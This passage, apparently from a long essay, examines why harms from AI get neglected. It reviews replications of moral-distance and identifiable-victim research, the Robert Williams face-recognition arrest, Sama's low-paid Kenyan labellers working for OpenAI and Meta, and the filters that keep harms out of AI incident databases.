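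PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports experiments on dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. Participants were more willing to sacrifice the victim when the victim seemed farther away, even when the action was the same, and they felt stronger negative emotions when the victim seemed closer.

Bauman's officials and drone operators are in a position like that of the participants in these dilemmas, while a researcher choosing a topic is more like the traveller with $500. Distance may therefore weaken the conscience of people who cause harm but have little direct effect on people who could help. Those who could help are still affected by how directly they encounter the victims. Nobody in London or California sees most of the distant victims, but a film or a long interview could change that without reducing the distance.

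### Do distant things seem more abstract?

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed a more general account of how distance could change thinking, called construal level theory. It holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away, and it counts four kinds of distance: time, space, social difference and unlikelihood. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's scheme includes all of these except unlikelihood.

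*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a piece of pie, which a person could think of as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or simply as a dessert. Abstract descriptions are useful at a distance because they change less from one setting to another. For example, a request to play some music, unlike a request to play a CD, makes sense even where nobody owns a CD.

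The theory suggests how distance could reduce concern for victims. People would think of distant victims more abstractly, seeing data workers abroad as a category but a neighbour denied a bank loan as a person. If people sympathise more with persons than with categories, they would feel less concern for the workers. Both steps need evidence, and researchers have tested the link between distance and abstraction far more than the link between abstraction and sympathy.

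The usual test of how abstractly people think is the Behavior Identification Form, which lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete choice is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". In 1998 Liberman and Trope had 32 people imagine doing such things either tomorrow or next year. Those thinking of next year chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.92). In 2006 Fujita and colleagues told 68 New York students to imagine a new apartment either three miles away or 3,000 miles away. Those imagining the farther apartment chose more abstract descriptions, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.55).

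Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers and found that distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on abstraction and on the judgments and behaviour expected to follow from it. But if journals mostly publish positive results, an average of published results will be too high. In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data using robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which corrects for this bias, and estimated that the effect on abstraction was close to zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull real effects towards zero, so a small estimate doesn't prove that there is no effect. New data would settle the question better than any statistical correction.

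*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested 11,775 people in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Two of its four experiments repeated the 1998 and 2006 studies, and the other two adapted them to social distance and likelihood. A positive number in the table means that people described distant things more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

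| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original d | New d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Near home; a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | Someone similar; someone dissimilar | No suitable original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | No suitable original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

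The effect for time amounts to about a third of one extra abstract answer on a 19-item form. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 5,000 participants, but the median earlier experiment had 70. The reversed result for social distance came from the form, whose abstract descriptions also sounded more flattering. People apparently prefer flattering descriptions of those who resemble them. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect fell to 0.006.

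Another group repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of construal level theory with samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract.

Defenders of the theory blame the way Calderon and colleagues ran their project. The published commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* cites inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of time.

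The complaint about inattention is weak, because Calderon and colleagues had already rerun the time analysis without the participants who failed a question about the instructions, and the estimate stayed at 0.08. The complaint that flattering wording distorted the answers is stronger. In Calderon and colleagues' own model, when an item's two descriptions were equally positive, imagining next year raised the odds of an abstract answer by roughly 25%. So distance in time may have a small real effect on abstraction.

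I would not use any of this to explain why some AI harms are neglected. An effect of 0.04 for spatial distance cannot explain much of why so few conference papers deal with data work. Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not the supposed effects of abstract thinking on behaviour. But if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, it is unlikely to change their behaviour in that way.

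### One named child or millions of hungry people

Charities have long believed that showing one person in need raises more money than giving statistics. The standard evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, and others showed a photograph of a little girl with a short description of her. People who read the facts gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

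Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the facts. The lesson nearly removed the difference by reducing gifts to the girl, and it barely changed gifts for the millions. In three further experiments, Small and colleagues varied the wording of the lesson, put the statistics next to the girl's picture, and prompted people to calculate before they gave. They concluded that thinking analytically reduces gifts to identifiable victims without raising gifts to anyone else.

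Small and colleagues proposed sympathy as the explanation, but their evidence for it was thin. Participants who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among people who read about the girl and had no lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but the researchers called this only suggestive. Each group had about 30 people.

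In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) separate two ideas within the "identifiable victim effect". Identifiability is whether donors know who the victim is, and singularity is whether there is one victim or a group. Small and Loewenstein isolated identifiability almost completely in an earlier field experiment, which Small and colleagues describe. They asked people to help build a house for a needy family, telling some that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose later. Nobody learned who the family was, yet people gave more when the family had already been chosen. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying the victim increased giving only when there was one victim.

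A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 effects and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifiability and helping. That is equivalent to roughly d = 0.1, compared with nearly 0.9 for the $1.66 gap in the student centre.

Maier and colleagues repeated the Save the Children study in 2024 and found no effect of identifiability. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their estimate as a partial eta squared of .000, with an interval from .000 to .003, compared with .06 in the original. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans online and found that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified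 one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

Stating a willingness to contribute in an online survey differs from giving away cash that a researcher has just handed you. But the average effects in the older literature were already small, and the results from the large new samples are closer to those averages than the student centre result is. Famous cases don't establish the identifiable victim effect either. The public sent more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987, but a fair test would also have to count all the injured children whose names and faces raised nothing.

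A personal story may hurt the cause of people who want laws rather than donations. Researchers measuring support for policies have sometimes found that stories about individuals win less support than statistics about the whole problem.

### Why concern doesn't keep up with the numbers

Concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which psychologists call insensitivity to scale or scope insensitivity. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

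Concern can be modeled as growing with the number of victims raised to a power below one. If the power were 0.3, a hundred times as many victims would produce only about four times the concern. If the result for birds is typical, the actual power is closer to zero. Some research on "compassion fade" suggests that concern can even fall once there is more than one victim, but that claim is close to Kogut and Ritov's, which did not replicate well.

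Proportions explain part of the pattern. Small and colleagues summarise work showing that people react more to the share of a group that suffers than to the number. Ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm people, whereas ten deaths in a population of many millions are "a drop in the bucket". A percentage is easier to judge than a raw count because it has a fixed range, from 0 to 100. A single named victim is one out of one, the highest possible proportion, which would give the identifiable victim effect a cause unrelated to faces or sympathy.

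Other surveys have found that people will pay more to prevent greater damage, though usually far less than in proportion to the damage. The evidence for this basic pattern has therefore held up better than the evidence for the identifiable victim effect. It is harder to say how much of the pattern is an error. Most people have limited money to give, and $5 may buy the same amount of help whether a crisis affects thousands or millions, so a donor who gives the same amount in both cases could be reasoning well. It would still be a mistake to judge the larger crisis no worse than the smaller one.

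### Robert Williams and the error rates

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had wrongly matched a still from the shop's security camera to his old driving licence photograph. The police held him for about 30 hours.

A month earlier, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing one photograph with another, many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The published results described a risk to a very large number of people without naming any of them.

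Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force runs 5,000 searches for Black suspects and 5,000 for white ones, and that the software sends officers after an innocent person in 1 of every 100 searches for Black suspects and 1 of every 1,000 for white ones. That makes 50 false leads against 5, a difference of 45 people, compared with one in the case of Robert Williams. Those 45 are only 0.45% of all the searches, so an official could easily present them as a small problem.

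The findings lead to different predictions about who would care.

- **Distance and directness.** A person in London who watches Williams describe his arrest should feel about as obliged to help as a person in Detroit who watches the same film, and more obliged than someone who reads a table of error rates. The Detroit resident might still feel more if she can do more, for instance by voting in the city's elections.
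- **Shared group.** Americans should care more than Londoners do, and people who think of Williams as one of their own should care most. This prediction has one of the larger and better-supported effects behind it.
- **Construal level.** Londoners should think about the arrest more abstractly than people in Detroit. On the new evidence, the difference would be too small to notice.
- **Identifiable victim.** The student centre result suggests that an appeal about Williams would raise more than twice as much as one about the error rates. The replications suggest that the two would raise about the same.
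- **Scale.** Ten times as many false matches would not produce anything like ten times the concern, particularly if the number of searches rose too and the percentage stayed the same.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced limits on selling face recognition to police in early June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The *New York Times* made Williams's case widely known about two weeks later, so that coverage cannot explain the companies' decisions. They had acted on the known disparities and the political climate, though that climate owed a great deal to one identifiable victim, Floyd.

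Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and under a 2024 settlement Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone. It is much harder to sue over an error rate than over an arrest, because courts generally require a plaintiff who has suffered a particular injury. A named victim can therefore matter a great deal to institutions even if a name doesn't increase the average person's sympathy.

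### From donors to people who choose research topics

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Small and colleagues recruited around a university, Calderon and colleagues' participants had a median age of 20, and Majumder and colleagues used an online panel. None of the experiments included a survey of AI researchers about which harms they would study, or measured how distant anyone felt AI harms to be. The closest evidence on AI professionals is Widder and Nafus's finding that engineers pass responsibility along the software supply chain. That finding concerns people who contribute to a harm, so it belongs with the dilemmas about hurting someone.

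A donor decides in a few minutes what to do with $5, whereas a researcher chooses a topic over months, usually from several, with supervisors, funders and reviewers watching. This should make her less sensitive to a photograph and perhaps more sensitive to numbers. But Small and colleagues' lesson is a reason not to expect too much of careful thought, since it led people to give less to the girl and no more to the millions. If that carried over, more analytical researchers would lose interest in vivid victims without gaining any in neglected ones. The failed replications weaken this worry too, because there may have been no effect for the lesson to remove.

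Psychologists could run a fairly simple direct test by sending machine-learning researchers one of two project proposals, identical except that the affected workers are in Ohio or in Kenya, and asking how important the work is. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would take about 800 people. Bo and colleagues' survey reached 93 safety and ethics experts, and a sample of that size, split in two, could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or more. The test would also need to vary how directly the researchers learn about the workers, because directness mattered in the one set of experiments that separated it from distance.

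## How outsourcing separates AI companies from their data workers

In the psychologists' experiments, physical distance hardly changed people's sense of duty when they learned of a victim's suffering equally directly. In data work, how directly anyone learns of workers' suffering depends on how companies organise the work. When an AI company hires a contractor, it buys labelled data at an hourly rate, and the contractor recruits, supervises and pays the people who produce it. Staff at the AI company can use the labels every day without learning what the workers earn or how the work affects them.

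### How organisations divide an act

Bauman's account of bureaucratic cruelty depends on the division of labour, which splits a large undertaking into many small jobs, most of which look harmless. Under the Nazi regime, one man dug coal and another drove a train, and neither job raised a moral question on its own. Only someone who saw the whole sequence could tell what it led to. Each person answered to a superior, who judged how well he had done his part. In a passage that Villegas-Galaviz and Martin quote, Bauman wrote that a bureaucracy looks for the best solution in terms that do not distinguish "between one human object and another".

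Zygmunt Bauman used the term adiaphorization for exempting actions from moral judgment and assessing them only by technical standards. *Confronting Moral Responsibility and Adiaphorization* (Kadiroğlu and Akan, 2025) traces the word to medieval church councils, which had a category for ideas that neither agreed nor conflicted with doctrine and that believers could accept or reject. An organisation can cause adiaphorization by treating a group of people as a means to an end, or by keeping strangers out of the everyday face-to-face encounters in which others might feel morally responsible for them. Both descriptions fit outsourced labelling. The comparison with Bauman's work on the Holocaust concerns only how organisations divide work, since outsourced labelling is far less grave than genocide.

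Kadiroğlu and Akan illustrate the idea with *The Zone of Interest*, a film about the family of the Auschwitz commandant, who live beside the camp wall and hear the prisoners scream. The family feels no concern for the prisoners because the institution has already determined how the family regards them. Bureaucratic distance can therefore exist between people who are physically close. This is relevant to Nairobi, where data workers had managers nearby.

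Huber and Munro (2014), in *"Moral Distance" in Organizations*, argue that the formal procedures Bauman describes are only one source of moral distance. Drawing on Kafka's fiction, they describe "ethical violence", which is condemnation or cruelty in the name of ethics, and find it in informal settings as well as formal ones. Novels can clarify a concept, but they can't show how common ethical violence is. The idea also fits data work only loosely, because nobody condemned the labellers. The closest parallel is that an ethical purpose or reputation can give people a reason to stop looking for harm. Workers read descriptions of abuse to make a chatbot less toxic, and their employer was a contractor that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company.

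### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

That contractor was Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. The *TIME* journalist Billy Perrigo revealed its work for OpenAI in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second system to detect and filter out such language, and training it required examples that people had labelled. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that the company began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama in November 2021. Three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers labelled the passages, with one team for each subject.

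The most junior labellers, who were the majority, earned a base salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was so explicit. With small commissions for speed and accuracy, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work.

One labeller told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a young child. "That was torture," he said. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. TIME later published an interview with another worker, Richard Mathenge, who spoke of "serious trauma". The companies disputed several parts of the workers' account.

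| Point in dispute | Workers and internal documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed an earlier *TIME* article about Sama | OpenAI asked for illegal images |

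The pay figures are well supported, because Perrigo read payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. The evidence on workload and psychological effects is weaker, since it comes from the accounts of a few anonymous people. The two workload figures differ widely, with 150 to 250 passages leaving roughly two to four minutes for each and 70 leaving nearly eight. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

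Sama said that the $12.50 an hour its client paid also covered offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, which is a fair reason not to treat the whole difference between that rate and a labeler's pay as profit. Still, by Sama's own figures, a labeler took home between 12% and 30% of the rate.

### What gets lost at each link

Researchers often describe AI development as a supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the definition from Cobbe and colleagues, in which several organisations contribute to the production, deployment and use of one system. The Kenyan case had four links, and some knowledge or responsibility was lost at each.

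OpenAI knew which texts it had sent to its contractor, Sama, which labels came back and what hourly rate it was paying. That rate did not show what the workers earned. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse material without penalty and would see only a limited amount of it. The workers' account contradicts the assurance about counselling. By leaving welfare to Sama, OpenAI lost any routine way of finding out whether the assurances were true.

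The outsourcing firm Sama knew both the client's price and the workers' wages, but its executives in San Francisco were separated from its staff in East Africa. In February 2022 it began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, for which it received $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. Some were labelled with OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said that it had not opened them, though whoever collected and sorted them had presumably seen them. Sama said that OpenAI had added the illegal categories after work began, and that Sama employees dealing with OpenAI had not vetted the request properly.

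The local employer in Nairobi judged labellers by accuracy and speed, and senior workers checked their output. In such a system, someone who slows down after reading something horrible shows up as having missed a target. Workers said pressure to be productive also made counselling rare. Some people do data work through online platforms without a local employer, and the client may see little more than their account number and approval rate.

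Labellers saw the material but had little contact with the people who had chosen it. In March 2022 one of them asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent. The document that recorded her question contained no answer. The labellers who spoke to Perrigo asked him not to name them because they feared for their livelihoods, so the people who knew most directly about the harm had reason to keep quiet about it.

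*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that knowledge of risks stays with individual firms in the AI supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. The paper is concerned with users who don't hear of a system's risks, but confidentiality can also stop news about workers from reaching developers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which every participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes between responsibility diluted among teams in one organisation and gaps in responsibility between organisations. Outsourced data work combines the two, since OpenAI and Sama each had internal divisions as well as a contract between them.

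### Responsibility as someone else's module

The best evidence of how developers experience this separation comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), the preprint of their 2023 article on software engineers and responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Programmers divide large systems into modules so that each person can use the others' parts without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus argue that this sensible way of managing complexity also divides up moral concern.

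The interviewees described their own responsibility differently depending on where they worked in the chain. One engineer who built general tools compared himself to a man whose equipment makes pipe that somebody else turns into gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation demonstration from existing components, did not check it for bias because he expected the client who deployed it to do so. Closer to the customer, a technical lead at a company selling virtual reality services to defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, since he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". So even people close to a product's final use could often leave the matter to a colleague.

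Widder and Nafus also found that firms passed ethics work down the hierarchy. Bias and privacy got attention when outside scandals or laws had made them prominent and engineers could turn them into a defined task. Firms often left other ethics work undone or gave it to low-status staff, including contractors. One team had a contractor document a model's limits and intended uses. By this logic, data workers are at a disadvantage both because no standard engineering task includes their welfare and because the people who might be asked to look into it are often contractors themselves.

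Applying these interviews to data work takes some inference, because the interviewees talked mostly about people downstream, such as a product's users, and much less about the people whose labour went into it. However, Widder and Nafus say that developers treat other people's code as an inert object, much like a shipment of goods, and labelled data could easily be treated the same way. Their sample was also small, with only one woman among the 27 interviewees.

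In the most telling counterexample, a client wanted that woman's team to track the movements of garment workers with computer vision. In the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the system would record a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only one who had looked at the videos. Her case supports the idea that seeing workers changes how developers act, although she could resist only by quietly delaying the project.

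### Distance, commercial interest and secrecy

If distance is the main cause of the neglect, people at AI companies would probably behave differently once they knew how data workers live. If the main cause is commercial interest, they would probably keep buying cheap labour anyway. If it is secrecy, some people know about the workers' conditions and prevent others from finding out. The Kenyan case contains evidence for all three causes.

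OpenAI was probably not trying to save on wages, because the sums were small. At $12.50 an hour, contracts worth $200,000 would pay for 16,000 hours of work. Doubling the take-home pay of labellers who earned $2 an hour would have added at most $32,000 over the whole project, excluding taxes. When Perrigo published his report, OpenAI was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion. It seems more likely that nobody with the power to change the terms asked about wages than that somebody calculated the saving and decided to keep it. The money mattered much more to Sama, whose profit came from the difference between the client's rate and its own costs. Higher pay would also cost more for a company that buys labelling on a far larger scale.

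Commercial interest explains the conduct of people near the workers better than distance does. One worker says that managers at the workers' own employer repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. Kenya's government is even closer to the workers in nationality and law. Gathimba (2026), a commentator giving her own reading of the government's motives in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side in another lawsuit. In that case, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Whether or not Gathimba is right about the motives in this case,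 a government can plainly have reasons to neglect people who live nearby.

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to learn of the problem. OpenAI does not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms. After *TIME* first wrote about Sama, a Lufthansa subsidiary had Sama remove evidence of their business relationship from its website. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI, has suggested that poor conditions for data workers may result from efforts to hide AI's dependence on them. These remarks make it harder for members to plead ignorance, since they could have learned of the industry's problem without knowing about one office in Nairobi. Academics have also neglected the subject, and only a few dozen conference papers on AI ethics are about labour. Secrecy and distance probably explain more of their neglect than that of companies, because academics have no contracts to protect.

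Companies outsource largely for commercial reasons, and the resulting division of work means that few employees ever have to choose between cheap data and a worker's health. Widder and Nafus similarly call profit incentives a "crude fact" behind the behaviour they describe, which they say engineers understand through the frame of modularity. Data workers can earn little even if hardly anyone at an AI company wants them to. Profit explains why this arrangement exists better than distance does, but distance is a good explanation of why so few employees object to it.

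One proposed reform would keep software development modular but have engineers attach notes on known flaws when software changes hands. Another would have companies routinely ask suppliers whether the people who labelled their data received a fair wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. Asking would make it more awkward for companies not to know, but it would not make them pay more, and a contractor competing on price has a reason to give a reassuring answer.

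### What publicity changed

In February 2022, before it wrote about OpenAI, *TIME* reported that Sama's moderators in Nairobi were reviewing images and videos of executions, rape and child abuse for Facebook for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. Sama attributes the decision to the request for illegal images, but four employees said managers had told them the article was the reason. Both may have contributed, since the image pilot took place in the month the article appeared.

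The labellers had not asked for the work to stop. When Sama's human resources staff said the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Sama moved most of them to work without the $70 bonus, which cut their pay by about 29% before commissions, and others lost their jobs. In January 2023, Sama also gave up a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, which led to the loss of about 200 jobs.

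Public attention worked mainly through reputation, and the easiest way for a company to protect its reputation was to end the business relationship. An interviewee at a software firm similarly told Widder and Nafus that the firm had cancelled a contract because its profits were threatened by a customer's widely reported conduct. Ending a relationship removes the company's connection with a harm but may do nothing for the people harmed, who may even end up worse off and harder for journalists to find.

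Workers have pursued other remedies. Mathenge was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union in May 2023, TIME reported. In Nairobi in April 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, data workers investigate their own workplaces with help from academics. This avoids part of the secrecy problem, because these workers already know things that outsiders would have to ask the company about.

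Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content for Sama, sued in 2022, saying that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. About 185 more former moderators sued in 2023. They accuse Meta, Sama and a second contractor, Majorel, of offences including human trafficking, union-busting and causing psychological harm, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). They also say that after Meta changed contractors, Majorel would not consider them for the same jobs. If this is true, changing contractors let Meta keep the service without the workers who had complained.

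Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it had no operations in the country and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the claims to proceed, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported, but the court declined to suspend the dismissals or make the companies keep paying salaries in the meantime. The ruling established that hiring through a contractor does not automatically protect a foreign company from being sued in Kenya, though it did not find Meta liable. This weakens one legal form of bureaucratic distance.

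Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide support from trained practitioners. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Sama's wage claim is hard to reconcile with *TIME*'s figures unless it was using a much lower minimum, which is possible because Kenya has no single minimum wage.

Progress since the appeal has been slow. allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed a ruling due in February 2026, and that one petitioner said the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. In April the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her affidavit for the company. This was a procedural step, although the headline of allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators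 in Case Against Meta, Sama* suggests a victory. It may still matter, because a named person from the company at the top of the outsourcing chain would have to answer questions from the moderators' side.

In the same month, Meta ended another large contract with Sama, which by then was labelling AI data for Meta rather than moderating posts. Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Neither report connects Meta's decision with the lawsuits, but the job losses show how little security the workers have when one client can end a contract that affects more than a thousand of them.

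Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators, one identified only by a code name, are seeking 3.6 billion shillings over similar claims. The main case came before the labour court again on 19 October 2026. In mid-November, Ngugi (2026) was still asking in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* who is accountable for the damage the moderators say the work did to them. One of the moderators had said in April that they were receiving no mental health care and that most were getting worse.

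## How a harm comes to be recorded, and which harms are missed

The pay of the Kenyan labellers became public because a journalist obtained their payslips. Most public records of AI harm also start with a news story. Researchers, officials and campaigners use collections of these stories to learn which harms are common, so they can easily overlook a harm that no journalist reports.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

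Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to capture the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

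Two examples show how unequal the chances of a harm being recorded can be. In one, a chatbot from an American company gives a shocking reply, which spreads online until the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

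In the chatbot case, anyone who reads the reply can see that something has gone wrong. A borrower who is refused a loan sees only her own refusal, and to find the pattern she would have to compare her case with those of similar people in other districts. The pattern is also hard to notice because the lender turns down only a few extra people each month, so no single event stands out.

A borrower who suspects unfair treatment may blame a clerk or her own low income, especially if nobody told her that software made the decision. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), most citizens know little about the harms of AI and often fail to report them. Organisational distance makes attribution even harder. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection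 that anyone can contribute to. Some of the victims encountered an AI system only while doing something else, such as applying for a job. In 32% of those cases the developer was unknown, even though someone had recognised that AI was involved.

Records are most likely to survive when institutions keep them. A large bank usually has files that a court can demand, but a small lender working through a phone app may keep little that a customer can ever see. Cases are sometimes recorded even when evidence is missing. In 2023, parents in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude pictures of girls at the local high school had been circulating. Police recovered no images, but the case still entered the database because the parents organised meetings, the town council commented and British newspapers covered the story. Poorer or more isolated families would struggle to attract that much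 help.

The people who hold a record also need a reason to pass it on. Reporting to the databases is voluntary and brings no reward (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Workers may fear for their jobs, as the Kenyan labellers did. Companies seldom volunteer anything. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and users of AI systems. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. A company that is open about its failures can even look worse than a secretive one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, includes a warning that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its counts.

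Language and location matter most at the capture filter. Agarwal and Nene found that in May 2024 the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times* were the AI Incident Database's most common sources. At that time AIAAIC, another public collection, listed 905 incidents, of which 424 concerned only the United States and 21 concerned India. American companies build many of the systems and Americans may encounter more of them, so the gap does not prove bias. Some foreign cases are still recorded, including one in the AI Incident Database from Almendralejo, a Spanish town where someone used an app to make nude pictures of young girls. That story was shocking enough to be reported in other languages.

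Once a report has been collected, it must still meet the definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both define an incident as an event, and AIAAIC requires the event to be sudden. A lending model that has been slightly unfair for years fits these definitions badly. The OECD's wording includes harm from the development of AI, so it could cover the mistreatment of data workers. The AI Incident Database's wording, "where an AI system is implicated", is harder to apply to people who suffered from reading texts. *Understanding AI and power* argues more broadly that existing hierarchies influence what counts as harm and whom people recognise as victims.

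### How small losses add up

Mengesha and colleagues point out that these biases multiply, just as the losses between a harm and a response do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and an unfair credit score in a poor district has a 50% chance. If the filters work independently and there are 1,000 harms of each kind, the database will contain about 531 chatbot cases (1,000 × 0.9⁶) and 16 credit cases (1,000 × 0.5⁶). Someone relying on these counts would think the chatbot problem was about 34 times as common, although the two are equally common.

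Improving one filter would not help much. If the database's editors searched well enough that credit cases passed the capture filter 90% of the time, while the other five filters stayed at 50%, the share recorded would rise only from 1.6% to 2.8%.

The filters are probably not independent. The case of a borrower who knows a lawyer and a reporter would be more likely to pass several of them. Fewer cases may therefore be lost than the multiplication implies, but those that get through will come disproportionately from well-connected victims.

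The number of records also doesn't show how many people were harmed. The Agent Incident Registry gives each event one record, however many people it affects. Under that rule, if the credit-scoring case did reach a database, thousands of borrowers would count for as much as one person's upsetting conversation with a chatbot.

### How the databases find their cases

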